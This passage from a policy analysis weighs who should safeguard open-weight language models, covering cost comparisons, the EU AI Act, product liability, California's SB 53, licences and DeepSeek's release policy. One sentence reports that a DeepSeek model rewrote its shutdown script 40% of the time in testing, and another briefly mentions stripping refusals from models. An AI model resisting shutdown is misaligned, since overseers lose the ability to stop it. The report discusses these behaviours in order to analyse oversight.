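Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, the total would rise by 63%, but a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would report 5% every time.

### Who can do it most cheaply?

Lawyers and economists often assign responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), legal scholar Philipp Hacker applied the idea to AI developers, arguing that fixing an error once in the model is better than "fixing the error in the deployment a thousand times". He cited a study that put the cost of complying with safety rules at roughly 1% of a large model's development cost.

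An example with invented figures shows when he would be right. A developer can spend $500,000 on refusal training, or leave safeguards to 1,000 deployers at $5,000 each. A fifth of the deployers do nothing, so the other 800 spend $4 million in total. Without any safeguards, each deployer's product would give ten seriously harmful answers a year, or 10,000 in all. Refusal training prevents 70% of them across all products. The deployers' own safeguards suit each product better and prevent 90%, but only in the 800 products that have them.

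| Who acts | Total cost | Harmful answers left | Cost per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | $500,000 | 3,000 | $71 |
| Deployers only | $4,000,000 | 2,800 | $556 |
| Both | $4,500,000 | 840 | $491 |

The deployers prevent slightly more harm than the developer, at eight times the cost. The 200 deployers who added no safeguards account for 2,000 of the 2,800 remaining harmful answers. A free classifier such as Shieldstral might reduce the $5,000 cost, but it wouldn't help the users of those 200 products.

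If deployers already have safeguards in place, the developer's refusal training prevents another 1,960 harmful answers at about $255 each. If the developer has already added refusal training, the deployers' safeguards prevent another 2,160 at about $1,850 each. On these figures, the developer should act first. Whether the deployers' safeguards are also worth the money depends on how bad the remaining answers are. The last row of the table is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the two kinds of safeguard fail independently, and a request that gets past refusal training may well get past a classifier too.

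The answer depends on the number of deployers. With 125 deployers, a fifth of them idle, the two options cost the same. For a specialised model with only 20 deployers, it would cost less to have the deployers add the safeguards.

Strict defaults can also impose costs on deployers who need answers the model refuses to give. If 100 of the 1,000 deployers each had to spend $10,000 on retraining the model, the total cost of the developer's option would be $1.5 million. It would reach the $4 million if 350 deployers had to do so. This is another reason for defaults to refuse what almost nobody needs and leave disputed subjects to the deployer.

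Deployers may also spend less on safeguards than they should. A company whose chatbot helps someone commit fraud usually doesn't pay the victim's losses, so it has little financial reason to buy a better filter. The same is true of the model's developer. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers who profit from a model's good uses should morally bear some of the cost of its bad ones, though in 2024 they saw no legal way to make developers do so.

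### Proposals for sharing the work

Narayanan and Kapoor's most practical proposal is to require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Like Hacker, they appeal to the least-cost avoider, but they identify that party as the host, which already has the accounts and logs, rather than the developer. Both views can be right, since a developer can cheaply reduce harmful answers and a host can cheaply spot a customer who keeps asking for them. The proposal does not address copies that people run privately.

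Tse and colleagues would divide the work of safeguarding a model among those who develop, distribute, adapt and deploy it. Developers would test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and publish the weights in full only if the risk was still acceptable. In less clear cases, they would release the model in stages or to approved users. Hosts, adapters and deployers would each need their own safety procedures, and download platforms would take over some of the checks on identity and use.

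Z.AI, which helped write the framework, cites its own release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group of customers used it on the company's servers, and finally Z.AI released the weights. This order is sensible, but Anthropic's complaint is about the same model, so the staged release evidently didn't settle whether releasing the weights was wise.

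The framework is better suited to risks that depend on a model's expertise than to everyday harms. It bases the amount of testing on how a model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models, and it recommends only light measures for models well below that level. Mistral 7B would have fallen into the lightest group in 2023. Yet even a weak model can encourage self-harm or write a fraudulent email, so a developer could follow the framework and still publish a model that does these things.

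Hacker wanted stricter control than either. He proposed that models above a certain level of performance run only on monitored servers, with special access for approved researchers. Every copy would then have a host who could add safeguards, but people could no longer run these models privately, and the companies that own the servers would have more power. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing that concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

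According to a summary of a podcast interview on Tubegraph, Mensch thinks regulators should hold application makers accountable for safe products, and that application makers would then demand more of the companies that train the models. This could work for a bank or a hospital, which has the staff to compare models and the money to change supplier. Deployers would need to know how often each model refuses harmful requests, which is the kind of information Paul Röttger asked Mistral to disclose in 2023. This approach would put no pressure on a deployer who runs a model at home and has no customers.

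## What do laws, licences and company policies require?

Mensch wanted regulators to hold application makers accountable instead of regulating models. The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives duties both to companies that develop general-purpose models and to companies that build products on them. For most open-weight models, though, the developer's duties concern documentation and copyright, and none requires the developer to train its model to refuse anything.

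### What a model's developer owes under the EU AI Act

A developer becomes the "provider" of a general-purpose model when it puts the model on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free or the developer is outside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider of a model in an online library is the developer who uploaded it, not the company that runs the library. DeepSeek therefore has duties for the models it posts on Hugging Face.

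The Act's basic duties for providers are to:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, for regulators who ask for it
- give information about the model to companies that want to build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

Open-source providers need only the copyright policy and the training summary. EU lawmakers reasoned that a model is already transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. That argument is weak on safety, because a company building a homework helper can download all of this and still not know how often the model refuses harmful requests. The exemption also frees the developer from recording its test results for regulators.

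To qualify for the exemption, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires services with many users to get a separate licence. The developer may still sell optional extras, so Mistral's hosted moderation service would not disqualify it. The information the developer publishes must also cover the model's limitations. Mistral's 2023 notice that its model had no moderation mechanism would be one such disclosure, although the Commission doesn't mention refusals.

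### Models with systemic risk, and models that others modify

The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial prompts), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than its size suggests, but not by arguing that its safeguards make it safe.

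DeepSeek-R1's training compute was probably well below the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. R1's later training added to this, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold.

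The law therefore requires safety testing for only the largest models, which leaves the same gap for everyday harms as the framework by Tse and colleagues does.

Someone who trains a published model further becomes the provider of the new version only if the extra training significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether that training took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For R1, that would mean training on about 5 trillion more tokens. A firm that trains R1 on 10 million tokens of its own documents uses less than a millionth of the original computation.

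People who remove a model's safeguards will normally fall below this threshold too. Even *Deep Ignorance*'s attempt to restore filtered knowledge used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and removing refusals usually takes fewer. The one-third test is only an indicator, so the Commission could still hold someone responsible for making a powerful model much more dangerous, but it concedes that few modifications currently meet the test.

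### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its rules. The table shows the dates that matter most for open-weight models and the products that companies build on them.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, copyright policy, training summary, systemic-risk duties | Model provider | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
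| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Provider of the chatbot or other system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content so that software can detect it | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent | Companies that supply or use such systems | 2 December 2026 |
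| Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Mainly the provider of the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates for marking, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives those for the ban and the high-risk rules. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment did not postpone the duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

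Mistral 7B, Mixtral, DeepSeek-R1 and the Pixtral models came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. The new ban comes closest to requiring a particular refusal. It applies most clearly to companies that offer a finished product, and less clearly to a developer that publishes only weights, because it concerns systems.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials still prefer to start with informal talks and to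 use these powers when companies don't cooperate (CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but for an open-weight model this could stop only the official downloads.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation for people who are hurt, which a regulator's fine does not provide. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. If one is late, its courts will have to keep using the older rules in the meantime.

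The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

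The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A person who only loses money to a fraud written with a chatbot's help can't claim under it.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model as a hobby is therefore exempt. A startup's position is harder to predict. It charges nothing for the weights, and the examples of commercial supply in the directive's preamble are supply for a price or for personal data. But under the directive, companies can also supply products commercially without charging for them. A startup that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services is arguably doing that, so it would be unwise to count on the exemption.

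If the exception does apply, a company that builds the free model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects, while the model's developer is not. Mensch argued for a similar division of responsibility.

It is also unclear whether an AI's answer counts as part of a product. The preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper did not become a defective product by printing a column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its bot's answers are information too. The better view is probably that the answers are what the software does, like the route a navigation program produces, but no court had settled this for chatbots under the new rules, which had yet to take effect.

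### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, because the law covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy.

All such developers must publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If a developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to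 these larger developers.

Most startups fall below at least one of the thresholds. A model would need about 30 times the training computation of DeepSeek-R1 to be covered. It is less clear whether the largest models of 2026 are covered, since developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. A startup with modest revenue whose model passed the computation threshold would have to produce the basic report but not the plan.

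The law is also about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not everyday harmful answers.

### What the licences allow

Many startups publish their weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two licences written for ordinary software. Both let people use, change, sell and pass on the work for any purpose, as long as they keep the required notices. Apache 2.0 also grants a licence to the contributors' patents and requires people to mark the files they have changed.

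Both also supply the work "as is", without any warranty, and disclaim the developer's liability for damage. Apache 2.0 makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". This suits a developer who thinks safety is the deployer's job. But a disclaimer mainly binds people who accept the licence. A customer injured by a chatbot has usually never seen it, and under the Product Liability Directive companies cannot contract out of their liability to injured people.

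Other licences restrict how people use a model. Meta's Llama licences come with a policy that forbids uses such as fraud and promoting self-harm. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must also get a separate licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a user threshold like that disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. A model with safety restrictions in its licence can qualify if those restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

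Mistral published Pixtral 12B under Apache 2.0 and Pixtral Large under a research licence that did not allow commercial use. Because a licence does not change a model's weights, the stricter licence could not make Pixtral Large's answers safer.

In general, only the developer or another owner of the rights can enforce a licence. The victim of a fraud can't sue the fraudster for breaking Meta's policy, although the fraud itself is illegal whatever the licence permits. The developer first has to find whoever broke the licence, which is close to impossible if the model runs on a private machine. Software licences also rest largely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights, because it protects human authorship and the weights are billions of numbers that a computer set during training. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract, and someone who got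 the file from a stranger may never have agreed to one.

Licence restrictions work better against identifiable companies than against anonymous users. A developer can complain to a host that sells a service the licence forbids, or ask Hugging Face to remove a modified copy. Mistral can't do either with Mistral 7B, because Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid any uses and its copyright permission is irrevocable. The company can put stricter terms only on later models.

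### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

Under DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk, the company's own staff decide whether to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek now approves its hosted service and its open weights separately, so a model could go into the company's app without becoming available to download. DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model, and with the leading models that companies offer only through their own services, in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

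The table follows the account by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Strict safeguards, tests without external guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
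| L3 | At least level with the leading hosted models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. That favours filtered training data and refusal training over the keyword list and reviewing model on its own servers. DeepSeek will also have to state in every model card that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for release, which is far more than Mistral published with its first model.

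The policy still leaves the hardest decisions to DeepSeek, which chooses the models for comparison and decides how wide the safety margin must be. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin. DeepSeek records the margin internally, so outsiders may learn that the company found one but be unable to check it.

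DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law, models and products, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The committee invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases, which should help. But the committee's members all work for a company that gains from releasing its models, and nobody outside the company has a veto.

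The thresholds for the tiers also shift as new models are released. When DeepSeek publishes an L2 model, that model may become the strongest open-weight one, and a slightly weaker successor would then count as L1. Tse and colleagues had warned that small increases in risk like these can add up. DeepSeek requires its assessors to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could catch the problem if the assessors take that requirement seriously.

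Much can depend on judgement even in the lowest tier, L1. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's abilities in Concordia's tests suggest it belongs there, although it rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time when tested without guardrails. 刘 describes L1 in terms of a model's abilities and 程 in terms of its risk, and a model like this could have limited abilities but still be high-risk. It would still have to pass the normal assessment, but without fixed limits, DeepSeek's staff would decide whether 40% was too high.

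According to 程, DeepSeek's licences and terms of use are meant to cover all the harms that the policy identifies. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't prohibit any use. Either these terms apply mainly to the hosted service, or DeepSeek will have to change how it licenses its weights.

DeepSeek can rewrite its policy and doesn't need a regulator's approval for decisions it makes under it. California's law, by contrast, allows fines for large developers that break their own published plans.

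### A harmful answer from a small firm's chatbot

Suppose a small online shop in Spain downloads an open-weight model under Apache 2.0. In early 2027, it uses the model, unchanged and with no added safeguards, to run a public customer-service chatbot. A customer writes about wanting to hurt themselves. The chatbot encourages them, and the customer is badly injured.

Under the AI Act, the shop is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model, since it hasn't modified the model. It would become the model's provider if the developer had clearly excluded the EU market. The shop must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI and that software can detect the chatbot's output as machine-made. A customer-service chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk, so a shop that has done both has probably met its main duties under the Act, even though the chatbot gave a harmful answer.

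The Spanish authorities could fine a shop that never told customers about the AI. For small companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a shop with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €30,000.

The developer must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training content. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it and reduce its risks. The shop can complain to the AI Office about a developer that breaks these rules, but an open-source developer whose model doesn't have systemic risk has no duty to give the shop safety documentation.

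The customer would probably seek compensation by suing the shop as the manufacturer of a defective chatbot. The shop could argue that the answer was only information, or that the customer's own actions caused the injury. The lack of safeguards would be the weakest point in its defence, because free classifiers were available and people can reasonably expect a shop's chatbot not to encourage self-harm. If the model card warned that the model had no moderation, the warning would weaken the shop's case more than the customer's, because the shop could have read it and the customer could not be expected to. Blaming the developer would not reduce what the shop owes the customer. The customer could also claim under ordinary Spanish negligence law if the shop had been careless.

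The customer might also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. That claim would depend on whether the developer supplied the weights commercially and whether a model that encourages self-harm is defective when its maker expected others to add the safeguards. If both were liable, the customer could recover the full amount from either, and if the shop paid, it might try to get some of the money back from the developer. The directive lets an integrator waive that right in a contract with a small software company. A developer of that size would argue that the Apache disclaimer is such a waiver, though the licence has no term on repayment between companies.

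California's SB 53 would place no duties on the shop, because the shop did not train any model, so the customer would have to rely on ordinary injury law. If the model were DeepSeek's, the company's policy would not help much, because it covers large-scale dangers and not encouraging one person to self-harm. If the customer had run the same weights on a laptop at home, the only company to sue would be the developer that gave the model away.
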